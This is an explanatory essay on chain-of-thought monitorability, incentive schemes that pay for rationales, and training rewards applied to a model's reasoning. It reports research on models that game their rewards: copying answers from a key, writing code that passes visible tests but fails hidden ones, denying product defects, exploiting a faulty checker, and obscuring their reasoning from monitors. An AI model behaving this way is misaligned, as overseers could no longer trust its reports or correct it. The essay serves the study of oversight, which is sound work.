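A model that has to write its steps down can still get them wrong. One of the competition problems in Yu and colleagues' experiment asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. After training, the model described it as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), took half of 6 times 1.5, and got 4.5. This response earns the full outcome reward. A reader who follows the steps also arrives at 4.5, so a high sufficiency score would not expose the mistake.

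### What frontier models can do without writing

Models differ in how hard a problem they can solve without writing out their reasoning, and in 2026 that limit rose quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute tests new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor these models are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". One of its tests measures which mathematics problems a model can solve without written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes.

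Astra may therefore not need to show its working on problems where earlier models had to. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers had already made a similar complaint in September, that Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text.

Outcome rewards are only one cause of unwritten reasoning, and may not be the main one. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models with lower perplexity, which are better at predicting text, also reason better without writing. Models learn to predict text in pretraining, before any reward for correct answers. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the link with perplexity. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve reasoning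 without writing. draganover cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its work through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing each token.

Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought, as can training on text that other models wrote. A model would need such control to hide a particular fact while still reasoning in writing, though neglect does not require it. The researchers caution that neither unwritten reasoning nor control over the text perfectly predicts how easily people can monitor a model.

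*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, warns that models' reasoning may become less readable as developers spend more computing power on training that rewards outcomes. Language models used to learn almost entirely from text that people had written or judged, which encouraged writing that people could follow. Outcome rewards don't provide that encouragement.

Many tasks are still far too long for any model to finish without keeping notes. If an agent spends a day writing a program, rewarding correct answers gives it a reason to keep notes it can use. But deciding to copy the expected results into the code takes much less thought than writing the program, so even an agent that needs detailed notes for its work could leave that decision out.

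## Payment schemes that reward reasons as well as answers

A supervisor who wants explanations can pay for them, but must decide how much each one is worth. A fixed fee would pay as much for a few vague sentences about base rates as for specific, useful news. Economists and computer scientists have therefore proposed schemes that base the payment on an explanation's effect, such as improving someone else's forecast.

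### What explanations add to a forecast

Srinivasan and colleagues measure the value of explanations in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds are 0 when the odds are even and 2 when the probability is about 88 per cent. They are convenient because separate pieces of evidence can be added together.

Suppose each expert's evidence, taken alone, shifts the log-odds towards the truth by 1 on average, and any two experts share half of their evidence. A supervisor who sees only their forecasts can't tell which part of each is shared. The best the supervisor can do is add up the experts' shifts and scale the total down to allow for the overlap. With t experts, this moves the log-odds by an average of

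t / (1 + 0.5(t − 1)),

which never gets past 2, however many experts report.

With rationales, the supervisor can count each piece of evidence once. How much each expert adds then depends on a parameter, α, which describes how quickly the experts run out of new evidence. If α = 0.5, the first expert adds 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0.35, and each one after that adds about 71 per cent as much as the one before. The total approaches

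1 + 0.5 / (1 − √0.5) = 2.71,

which corresponds to a probability of about 94 per cent if the odds were even to begin with.

| Experts heard | Log-odds, forecasts only | Log-odds, forecasts and rationales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.63 |
| Limit | 2.00 | 2.71 |

If α is 1, both columns end at 2, and rationales only help the supervisor reach it sooner. If α is close to 0, forecasts with rationales can approach certainty, while forecasts without them still stop at 2. Suppose a hundred forecasters all read the same tracking page and each phones a different driver. A mistake on the page affects every forecast, and averaging won't remove it. If the forecasters explain their reasoning, the supervisor can count the page once and give full weight to what each driver said.

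### Why paying for improvement doesn't buy reasons

An expert paid for improving the supervisor's forecast is better off leaving out a rationale that takes effort to produce, because the supervisor will adopt a trusted expert's forecast without one. That forecast already reflects every earlier report, so the supervisor has no reason to adjust it.

An expert who correctly believes that the parts have a 70 per cent chance of arriving, and raises the supervisor's estimate from 50 to 70 per cent, earns 0.08 on average under the logarithmic rule. If writing up the reasons costs the expert 0.05, doing so reduces the average net gain to 0.03.

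Srinivasan and colleagues' remedy, which they call a deliberation mechanism, works like this:

1. Before anyone reports, the supervisor promises to leave the forecast unchanged after any report that lacks a rationale. A bare number then earns nothing.
2. Whoever funds the scheme multiplies each expert's payment by enough to cover the cost of explaining.
3. The experts report in turn, each having read all the earlier reports, and the supervisor updates the forecast after every explained one.
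4. Once the outcome is known, each expert earns the improvement in the supervisor's forecast times the multiplier. The supervisor earns a score for the accuracy of every forecast along the way.

If everyone expects the supervisor to keep the promise and the others to be honest, no expert gains by leaving out the rationale or misreporting the forecast. In the example, the expert now chooses between 0.03 and nothing, so no multiplier is needed. A later expert who expects to improve the score by only 0.01 would need a multiplier above 5.

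Raising the multiplier for later experts seems to make fraud possible. Suppose an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening, the first expert has a multiplier of 1 and the second a multiplier of 5, and the two are secretly working together. The first invents a rationale that lowers the forecast to 1 per cent, and the second exposes the mistake and brings it back to 50. Together they gain 15.6 if the event happens and lose 2.7 if it doesn't, an average profit of about 6.5, without giving the supervisor any information. Giving everyone the same multiplier prevents this, because the two payments then cancel. But that multiplier has to be the largest any expert needs, which makes the scheme more expensive.

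### The cost of ignoring unexplained reports

The promise requires the supervisor to ignore useful information. If a reliable expert sends an unexplained forecast of 70 per cent, the supervisor has to stay at 50 per cent and loses the 0.08 that the better forecast was worth. A supervisor whose own pay depends on accuracy will be tempted to use the forecast anyway. Experts who foresee this will stop writing rationales, and the scheme will fail. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest a separate, paid supervisor when people doubt that the funder would keep the promise, but that supervisor faces the same temptation because the scheme pays for accuracy at every step.

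Software could make the promise credible by deleting unexplained reports before the supervisor sees them. This would be easy if the supervisor were a language model, which Srinivasan and colleagues consider a natural fit because the job mostly involves reading and summarising text. But some information would still be lost, because an expert whose reasons are confidential, or who recognises a bad supplier without being able to say how, could not take part.

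A more serious weakness is that the scheme does not penalise false rationales. It strictly rewards an honest forecast, but any rationale that supports the same forecast earns the same payment. Suppose the first expert reaches 70 per cent by reading the tracking page but claims to have phoned the depot. The supervisor still moves to 70, so the expert is paid the same. The second expert has also read the page, mistakes the phone call for separate evidence, and moves the forecast to 84 per cent when it should have stayed at 70. The false rationale lowers the supervisor's expected score by about 0.07, but by then the first expert's payment is fixed.

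To discourage this, Srinivasan and colleagues would also give each expert a share of the supervisor's later scores. If that share were a tenth, the false phone call would reduce the first expert's reward by about 0.007. That is enough to make an otherwise indifferent expert tell the truth, but not enough to make an expert reveal a source worth more than that to them. Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiments, but call them a natural next step.

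### Paying for evidence separately

Srinivasan and colleagues' scheme has little room for traders who have an opinion but can't put their reasons into words, or who draw a different conclusion from evidence that is already public. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) instead lets each trader submit a forecast, some evidence or both.

Their market uses the logarithmic market scoring rule with a multiplier that falls as good evidence accumulates. A trader's payment is

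new multiplier × ln(new forecast) − old multiplier × ln(old forecast),

where each forecast is the probability given to whatever then happened. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a smaller multiplier brings a score closer to zero. A trader who supplies evidence and leaves the forecast alone therefore can't lose. The table shows what such a trader earns by lowering the multiplier from $10 to $9, assuming that the market's forecast is right on average.

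| Market's forecast | Payment if it happens | Payment if it doesn't | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.69 | $0.69 | $0.69 |
| 70% | $0.36 | $1.20 | $0.61 |
| 90% | $0.11 | $2.30 | $0.33 |
| 99% | $0.01 | $4.61 | $0.06 |

The average payment equals the fall in the multiplier times the remaining uncertainty, so evidence earns most when the market is undecided, which is when a supervisor most needs it. The scheme also suits experts who dislike gambling. Gensyn's *Markets That Explain Themselves* gives the example of a lawyer who has never placed a bet but earns money by submitting one contract clause that an AI model misreads.

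Hossain and colleagues prove two main results for questions that a real-world outcome will settle. First, participants do best by submitting all their evidence, because extra evidence can only lower the multiplier further. Second, the sponsor can lose at most the starting multiplier times the natural logarithm of the number of outcomes, which is $6.93 for a yes-or-no question with a starting multiplier of $10. Payments for evidence come out of the same budget, which leaves later traders less to earn from their forecasts.

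The reward for full disclosure can be tiny, though. Suppose the market stands at 50 per cent and a trader's evidence makes the trader 99 per cent sure. The forecast alone earns $6.37 on average. If the evidence lowers the multiplier to $9, submitting it as well raises the average to $6.43. The trader would do better to withhold the evidence if writing it up takes more than six cents' worth of effort, or if the trader hopes to trade on it again. The proof considers one trade at a time, so it leaves out any later profit from knowing something that other traders don't.

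It also assumes that evidence costs nothing to find, which sets aside the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox. Evidence that costs $1 to find isn't worth finding for a payment of 69 cents. Hossain and colleagues leave this problem open. The paper reports no experiments. Two of its four authors work for Gensyn AI, which promotes the design as an alternative to betting sites such as Polymarket.

### Measuring the quality of evidence

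The multiplier depends on the quality of the evidence, so someone has to measure it. For events with an outside outcome, Hossain and colleagues suggest asking a language model for its forecast before and after it reads each new submission. The more the forecast changes, the higher the submission's quality is rated. Irrelevant or repeated material shouldn't change a good judge's forecast.

But a piece of evidence that matters only in combination with others doesn't change the judge's view on its own either. Alice would earn nothing for revealing her coin toss before Bob reveals his, so she has the same reason to wait as under the ordinary market scoring rule.

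Splitting up a submission can also inflate its quality. In the example of the strike and the railway, the two facts count for 0.31 and 0.09 if a seller submits them one after the other, but for only 0.04 in total if the seller submits them together. A seller who releases the misleading fact first and corrects it afterwards therefore gets about nine times as much credit. This seems to violate Hossain and colleagues' own requirement that the order of a trader's submissions shouldn't matter.

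### Letting the evidence decide

Some questions, such as which of two AI models is better at reviewing contracts, will never have an answer from outside the market. For these, Hossain and colleagues settle the market using the evidence it collects. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its correct answer, and it supports every model that gets the question right. Once the market has collected a set number of these, the winner is drawn at random, with better odds for a model that has more support.

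The draw is random because a trader could otherwise change the result by withholding a few items. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the leading model. Suppose model A gets 70 of 100 clauses right, model B gets 40, and one trader holds 20 of the 100. The last column shows what someone who could calculate the exact chances would earn by correcting a 50 per cent forecast, with a multiplier of $10.

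| Temperature | Chance that A wins | Most that the trader can shift this by withholding | Profit from a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | No useful limit | $5.02 |
| 1 | 57% | 10 percentage points | $0.11 |
| 10 | 51% | 1 percentage point | Under $0.01 |

Removing the incentive to withhold information makes the market's outcome close to a coin toss. Hossain and colleagues reply that the draw only decides who gets paid, and that anyone who wants the answer can count which model got more clauses right. But forecasters then have almost nothing to gain, and the market becomes mainly a way of buying evidence.

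The count is a fair answer only if the items are a representative sample. In the model, traders already hold their evidence and decide only whether to submit it, but real traders also choose where to look for it. Someone who has bet on A can search only for clauses that B misreads and submit every one they find. The proposed quality score also gives no credit for clauses that both models get right, so the collection will tend to exaggerate how often the models differ.

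False or irrelevant evidence is a bigger danger here than in a market with an outside outcome, because it can change who wins. A language model decides whether to admit each item of evidence. Anyone who disagrees can bid for the right to challenge the decision, put up a stake and write a counter-argument. If the model reverses its decision, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward, and otherwise loses it. Hossain and colleagues decided against letting other traders vote, because traders would approve evidence that helped their own bets, and those planning to trade later might reject all evidence to keep the multiplier high. The researchers accept that the language model remains a single point of failure.

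### Paying by the final forecast

Even a simple fact can be hard to settle. Gensyn describes a 2025 betting market on whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit, where the answer changed from yes to no over nine days of disputes. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) avoids the need for an outside answer by treating the market's last forecast as if it were the truth.

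Forecasters arrive one at a time and see every earlier forecast. After each one, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The final few forecasters get a flat fee, and everyone else earns according to how much they moved the forecast towards the final one. Someone who moved it from 50 to 70 per cent gains 0.25 if the market ends at 90 and loses 0.26 if it ends at 30.

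An honest forecaster expects the final forecast to equal their own on average, because later forecasters will build on it and adjust it only as their evidence warrants. But a forecaster can earn more by exaggerating to push others towards certainty. Starting from 50 per cent, they earn 0.08 if the market ends up agreeing with them at 70 per cent, but 0.37 if it agrees with them at 90. The flat fee counters this by ensuring that, between any paid forecaster and the last one, enough independent evidence arrives to outweigh the exaggeration.

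By Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, six further forecasters are enough if each has a test that is right 80 per cent of the time, like Alice's and Bob's inspections. If some tests are right 60 per cent of the time and others 90 per cent, the guarantee requires about 300. Fewer might be enough in practice, because the formula covers the worst case.

The proof also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and that their evidence is independent given the truth. This rules out the shared tracking page, which is the situation that makes rationales useful. If the page is wrong and everyone relies on it, the final forecast will be wrong too, and the people who moved it in that direction will earn money for doing so. The market also doesn't pay for explanations. In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan and colleagues sketch a version that does. The supervisor ignores unexplained reports and pays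 experts for moving the forecast towards the supervisor's final belief. They expect later experts to correct misleading rationales, but the paper doesn't test this.

### A market with a chat

Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, show with an example that forecasts alone can pool experts' knowledge badly. Suppose a part failed because of its design, its steel or its welding, each equally likely beforehand. One expert has ruled out the steel and another has ruled out the welding. Each now puts the chance of a design fault at 50 per cent, although they could be certain of it if they shared what they had ruled out.

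Publishing the two forecasts may not help, because neither expert knows what the other ruled out. They will raise their forecasts to 100 per cent if they assume they ruled out different causes, and stay at 50 if they assume they ruled out the same one. If they know nothing about the overlap, they may settle at about 69. Each expert could remove the ambiguity with one sentence saying which cause they ruled out.

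Osipov and Osipov propose a market with play money and a public chat. Everyone starts with the same amount, and trading ends only after a period without activity. A random draw then decides which side wins, with a probability equal to the final price. The organisers ask everyone to trade as if the truth would decide the outcome, and to post their evidence after buying. They can also award real prizes in proportion to each person's final balance.

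The expert who ruled out the steel can buy shares in "design fault" at 33 cents and then post the proof. Other traders then bid the price up to 50 cents, and the expert gains 17 cents a share. Unlike Kyle's insider, this expert wants everyone to learn the evidence, because a trader with little play money can't move the price far alone. The expert needs to buy before posting the proof, because the price rises once others have seen it.

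Osipov and Osipov prove that everyone will share their evidence if everyone expects the others to follow the invitation, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. Experts must be able to prove what they know, false claims must have no effect, and there must be enough uninformed traders to keep the price in line with the public evidence. The basic proof also assumes that experts don't think about what other informed people may know. Osipov and Osipov argue, without a full proof, that the scheme would still work without some of these assumptions.

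Their best evidence comes from an older experiment in which people traded on the order in which three simulated genes activate one another. When each person's information was private, the market failed to pool it in half the cases. When the information was public, the final price was right every time. This supports using a chat, but the experiment didn't test whether traders would post their evidence willingly, or what happens when a market settles at its own price.

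*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical of markets of this kind. It describes a market on whether scientific results would replicate. The market predicted 75 per cent of the outcomes correctly, even though the researchers eventually settled it at its final prices. But the traders had believed that the real replications would decide their winnings, so the result does not show how well traders would predict if they knew the market would settle at its own prices. The review compares such a market to a bubble, because nothing outside it gives the shares a value. In Osipov and Osipov's market, a trader who expects others to buy regardless of the evidence can profit by buying too.

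### Scoring language models against one another

Only one of these approaches comes with experiments on AI systems. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction, which rewards an answer for making other participants' answers easier to predict. Several language models answer the same question. A separate scoring model estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first on its own and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's score is

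ln(probability after reading) − ln(probability before).

If the scoring model assigns Bob's answer four times the probability after reading Alice's, Alice scores ln 4, or about 1.39. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can help predict even other people's mistakes, while a misleading answer helps less or makes the prediction worse. If everyone shares the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher score.

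The answers in the experiments were typically 300 to 1,000 words long and included the chain of thought, so most of the score came from the reasoning. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the scoring model had only 135 million parameters and nobody supplied the correct answers. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as a judge to grade the answers directly worked less well.

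Small scoring models could also help catch large models that were misleading on purpose. Direct grading did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because a weak scorer can't solve the problem itself and has to rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and gets a lower score. They found a similar pattern with a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human ratings, to mislead people.

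But larger scoring models often made the method worse. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was correct. Correlations with a right-or-wrong measure tend to be low even when the scoring works well, so their signs and how they compare with each other matter more than their size.

| Parameters of the scoring or judging model | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
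|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest scoring model, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Averaged by subject area, scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). A developer would therefore need some questions with known answers to find out where the method works, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

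The scheme also depends on enough of the other participants being honest. When at least two of four were deceptive, a scoring model with 7 billion parameters scored deceptive answers higher than honest ones. A smaller model did better, but its results were mixed when three were deceptive. The proofs cover a single participant who starts to deceive, not several who do so together. This is a serious gap for AI agents because copies of one model may share a false belief without colluding.

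### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What earns payment | Who checks the reasons | What it assumes | Tested by its authors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring unexplained reports | Improving the supervisor's forecast with an explained report | The supervisor and later experts | The supervisor keeps the promise and will learn the outcome | No |
| Evidence market with an outside outcome | Forecasts and evidence, separately | A language model | Evidence is free to find, and traders don't plan further trades | No |
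| Evidence market settled by its evidence | Forecasts and evidence, separately | A language model, with paid challenges | Nobody holds too much of the evidence or searches selectively | No |
| Self-resolving market | Moving the forecast towards the final one | Nobody, since it asks for no reasons | Shared starting beliefs, and evidence that is independent given the truth | No |
| Market with a chat | Buying shares before posting evidence that moves the price | The other traders | Experts can prove what they know and expect others to trade honestly | No |
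| Peer prediction | Making other participants' answers easier to predict | A small language model | Shared starting beliefs and no collusion | Yes, on language models |

The recursive inspection protocol for buying information is a similar scheme, since it also pays for a fact according to how useful it is to someone else. None of these schemes can detect whether the reasons an agent gives are the ones that produced its answer. An AI forecaster might copy 70 per cent from a rival and then find the tracking page, which happens to support the same figure. If it submits the page as its rationale, the evidence is real, the supervisor's forecast improves and later experts can avoid counting the page twice. The agent earns the full payment even though the page played no part in its forecast.

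## Training rewards that act on the reasoning itself

Unlike an employer of human forecasters, the developer of a language model can read the reasoning that came before an answer and make the reward depend on it. Researchers disagree about whether this is wise. Some would reward clear or faithful reasoning, because a reward for correct answers doesn't take it into account. Others would keep the chain of thought out of the reward, because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write whatever its graders like.

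### The case for rewarding it

Yu and colleagues, who added measures of the reasoning to an outcome reward, belong to the first group. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues make a fuller argument in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that developers should train models to be monitorable, much as they already train them to be helpful. A model is monitorable if someone who reads its reasoning can tell what it will do. They argue that other parts of training change the reasoning even if developers leave it out of the reward. For example, developers shorten reasoning to save money and fine-tune models on new documents.

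Their experiments show that reasoning can stop being informative even when nobody rewards or penalises it. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model solved hard mathematics problems that were graded by a faulty checker, which accepted any negative number as correct. The instructions hinted at the fault. Training on the checker's verdicts alone taught the model to write what looked like genuine working and then answer with a negative number. A second model, which read the question and the working but not the answer, became much worse at detecting this. The same happened in a task of translating mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, where a meaningless translation earned the reward as long as it compiled.

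This looks like neglect, since writing down a negative number requires no intermediate steps. But the researchers chose tasks with known loopholes, so the experiments can't measure how often ordinary training has this effect.

### The case for leaving it alone

Ungraded reasoning is useful evidence because training does not reward the model for making it look good. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that this ability to monitor models may be fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Anwar and colleagues write that the usual response has been to avoid training against the reasoning.

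Penalising a model for bad content in its reasoning can teach it to hide that content without changing its behaviour. Rewarding good content carries a similar risk, because the grader's score depends only on the text. A model could learn to write reasoning that makes it look competent, much as the buyers in Prat's model chose the supplier that made them look competent.

Højmark and colleagues asked a late training checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the request indicated that a grader was rewarding even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. A model like this would presumably also adopt any style of reasoning that it thought graders preferred.

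By late 2026 there was also less monitorability to protect, as tests by Taylor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute showed. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI says the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

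This decline supports arguments on both sides. Anwar and colleagues could reply that it happened while developers were not training models to be monitorable, and Pachocki and colleagues expect it to continue as models become more capable. But a model that can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning has more freedom to write reasoning for show, so any reward for good-looking reasoning is riskier than before.

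### When the text and the answer pull apart

Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues propose a framework for predicting which rewards will make reasoning less informative. They divide the total reward into a part that depends only on the final output, which shapes the computation that leads to the answer, and a part that depends only on the chain of thought, which shapes its wording. They predict that the reasoning will become less informative when the wording that scores well can't describe the computation that scores well.

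| Relation to the outcome reward | Example of a reward on the text | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned:** writing text that scores well makes the model reason better | Marks for sound steps | Easier to monitor |
| **Orthogonal:** text can score well and still describe the computation | A bonus for writing in capitals | No change |
| **In conflict:** text that scores well can't describe the computation | A harsh length penalty on a task with many steps | Harder to monitor |

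The researchers tested this with a task in which a model follows a coin through a series of flips and reports how it ends up. A monitor checked the chain of thought for reasoning about the coin. One of the conflicting rewards was a length penalty.

If training subtracted 0.001 from the reward for each character of reasoning, writing "The coin is now tails." or its equivalent after each of 20 flips would reduce the reward by 0.44, while writing a single digit each time would reduce it by 0.02. The model needs the intermediate steps to get the answer, but it can record them just as well in a string of ones and zeros, so the penalty favors the string. Someone who sees only the string can't tell that it refers to a coin.

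In the experiment, the length penalty led the model to use abbreviations that obscured what it was reasoning about. Monitoring collapsed under the rewards classed as conflicting but still worked well under the others. A second task, involving code with hidden vulnerabilities, showed the same pattern. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to train on, apparently because language models tend to write down what they are doing unless strongly discouraged. This may explain why some earlier researchers found no harm when they put pressure on the reasoning.

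A length penalty can leave reasoning readable but less complete. Anwar and colleagues used one to shorten the reasoning of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on hard science questions, from a median of 886 tokens to 256. Accuracy stayed about the same, and so did legibility, at 0.96 out of 1 compared with 0.97. But coverage, a score for whether the reasoning contains the steps needed to reach the output, fell from 0.89 to 0.74. Readers lose nothing when a model cuts repetition, so how much a length penalty conflicts with the outcome reward depends on how much repetition there is to cut.

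The framework assumes that the chain of thought initially describes the model's computation. It therefore doesn't explain the experiment with the faulty checker, in which the chain of thought stopped being informative even though it wasn't rewarded directly. A reward's classification can also change during training. A reward for describing a general method is aligned with the outcome reward while the model uses such a method, but conflicts with it once the model finds a shortcut that earns more.

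### Marking steps and convincing a checker

The most direct kind of process reward marks each step. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared it with an outcome reward on school mathematics. The two led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but to get sound steps as well, the researchers needed either marks for the steps or a model trained to imitate such marks. Their best system reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4 per cent, from 14.0 per cent in the best earlier work.

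Grading the reasoning steps would catch the model that described a square as a triangle and still got the right area, but not the model that copied 408 from the answer key and then wrote out a multiplication.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that training a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions harder for people to check under time pressure. So they rewarded the model for correct solutions that a smaller, weaker model, the verifier, would accept.

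A verifier trained only on honest attempts is easy to fool. The researchers therefore also trained the solver in a second role, rewarding it for getting the verifier to accept wrong solutions, and retrained the verifier on the results. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the solver's work in its original, helpful role, although its training did not use their judgements. However, the solver got fewer problems right than one trained for correctness alone.

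The second role teaches the verifier to reject solutions that only look right, so the solver is rewarded for more than looking good. The verifier still can't detect whether the solver reached its answer in the way the solution describes. Readers can check the resulting reasoning, which may be all they need to judge whether a solution is correct, but a supervisor who wants to know why an agent acted as it did needs more.

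### Reasoning that predicts the output

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding reasoning for how much information it carries about the model's own output, beyond what the question already provides. This quantity is conditional mutual information, which also determines a forecaster's expected reward under the logarithmic market scoring rule. The method needs neither marked steps nor a checker.

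The model makes several attempts at the same question. For each one, the researchers compare how likely its output is after its own reasoning with how likely the same output is, on average, after the reasoning from every attempt in the group:

reward = ln(probability after own reasoning) − ln(average probability after each attempt's reasoning).

(They also divide by the length of the output, which makes no difference if the answer is a single token.)

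Suppose a model attempts 17 × 24 four times, calculating 408 twice and mistakenly calculating 398 twice. Each time, it has a 90 per cent chance of giving the number it calculated as its answer and a 10 per cent chance of giving the other number.

| Attempt | After own reasoning | Average over the group | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates 408, answers 408 | 90% | 50% | 0.59 |
| Calculates 398, answers 398 | 90% | 50% | 0.59 |
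| Calculates 398, answers 408 | 10% | 50% | −1.61 |
| Takes 408 from a key, whatever it writes | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Calculates 408, as do all the others | 90% | 90% | 0 |

A wrong answer gets the same reward as a right one if the reasoning leads to it, and an answer that contradicts its reasoning gets a large penalty. The last row shows a limit of the method. When every attempt reaches the same short answer, each attempt's reasoning predicts it equally well, so the reward doesn't distinguish between the attempts. Programs and longer replies vary more from attempt to attempt.

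The method has two safeguards. The top quarter of attempts in each group all get the same reward, so training concentrates on the less informative ones. The researchers also penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by inventing a private code in which, say, "multiply carefully" meant 408.

This training uses no outside monitor, so the model can't learn to evade a particular one. But because the model itself judges how informative its reasoning is, reasoning that only it can understand would also score well. Anwar and colleagues report anecdotal signs of this in their first paper, although current models are not very good at encoded reasoning.

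### What the information reward changed

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues started with a model that often wrote programs that passed two visible tests but failed a third, hidden one, and didn't mention this in its reasoning. They trained some copies with the information reward and others, for comparison, with a reward for writing more.

| Training | Cheated | Wrote correct code | Cheats a monitor caught | False alarms |
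|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Reward for length | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

The two trained versions wrote about the same amount, so length explains little of the difference. Cheats that escaped the monitor fell from about 85 per cent of all attempts to about 17 per cent, mostly because the model cheated less. When the researchers swapped reasoning between the old and new versions, the new reasoning led even the old version to write correct code. Training had mainly made the model more likely to write the kind of reasoning that already accompanied honest programs. The monitor still missed more than 60 per cent of the remaining cheats.

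A second test used a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects without mentioning it in its reasoning. The information reward cut false denials from 55.6 to 24.5 per cent of cases with a defect, and the monitor caught 93.1 per cent of the remaining ones, up from 39.5. The length reward also reduced denials, but mostly because the model refused to answer.

The reward also restored some of what the length penalty had removed from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. These figures are from Anwar and colleagues' first paper, which used a simpler version of the method.

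| Version | Median length in tokens | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 886 | 0.89 |
| Shortened | 256 | 0.74 |
| Shortened, then trained with a tight limit on changes to the output | 341 | 0.81 |
| Shortened, then trained with a loose limit | 598 | 0.86 |

In a similar experiment in the later paper, rewarding length alone was competitive with the information reward. In this case, the model may have needed little beyond being allowed to write more.

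The later paper also tested models that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor. A monitor read part of a model's reasoning about a harmful request and predicted whether the reply would be safe. After training, the monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe replies, rose by 5 to 11 percentage points on three sets of requests, even though the reasoning was slightly shorter.

The evidence that the reasoning became more faithful is less consistent. In the programming and customer-support tests, outputs became more dependent on the reasoning and agreed with it more often. With the harmful requests, outputs didn't become more dependent on it. On the science questions, the share of GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 41.9 to at most 45.5 per cent, an increase well within the margin of error.

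Training with this reward can have side effects too. In the first paper, the researchers applied it to a model facing harmful requests, some of which contained clues that they were tests. The share of requests the model carried out fell from 34.2 per cent to between 5 and 12, though nothing in the reward mentioned refusing. The share of the time the model mentioned being tested fell from 11.8 per cent to 7.2 with a loose limit on changes to the output, but rose to 28.1 with a tight limit. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had become more open about its suspicions or more suspicious.

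### A faithfulness reward that missed

Another way to train for faithfulness is to reward a model when its decisions depend on its reasoning. Mendi and Bent (2026) tried this in *Why2Speak* with an 8-billion-parameter model that followed a group conversation and decided at various points whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Speaking was the right choice about 13 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1, or 1.3 if cutting the reasoning off partway would have changed the decision.

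The reward had no clear effect on faithfulness. The researchers measured this by comparing how often decisions stayed the same when they cut off the second half of the reasoning and when they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. If the content of the reasoning matters, decisions should stay the same more often with half the reasoning than with filler. The table shows the difference in percentage points.

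| Training | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | | |
| Reward for correct decisions | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 |
| The same, with the faithfulness bonus | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 |

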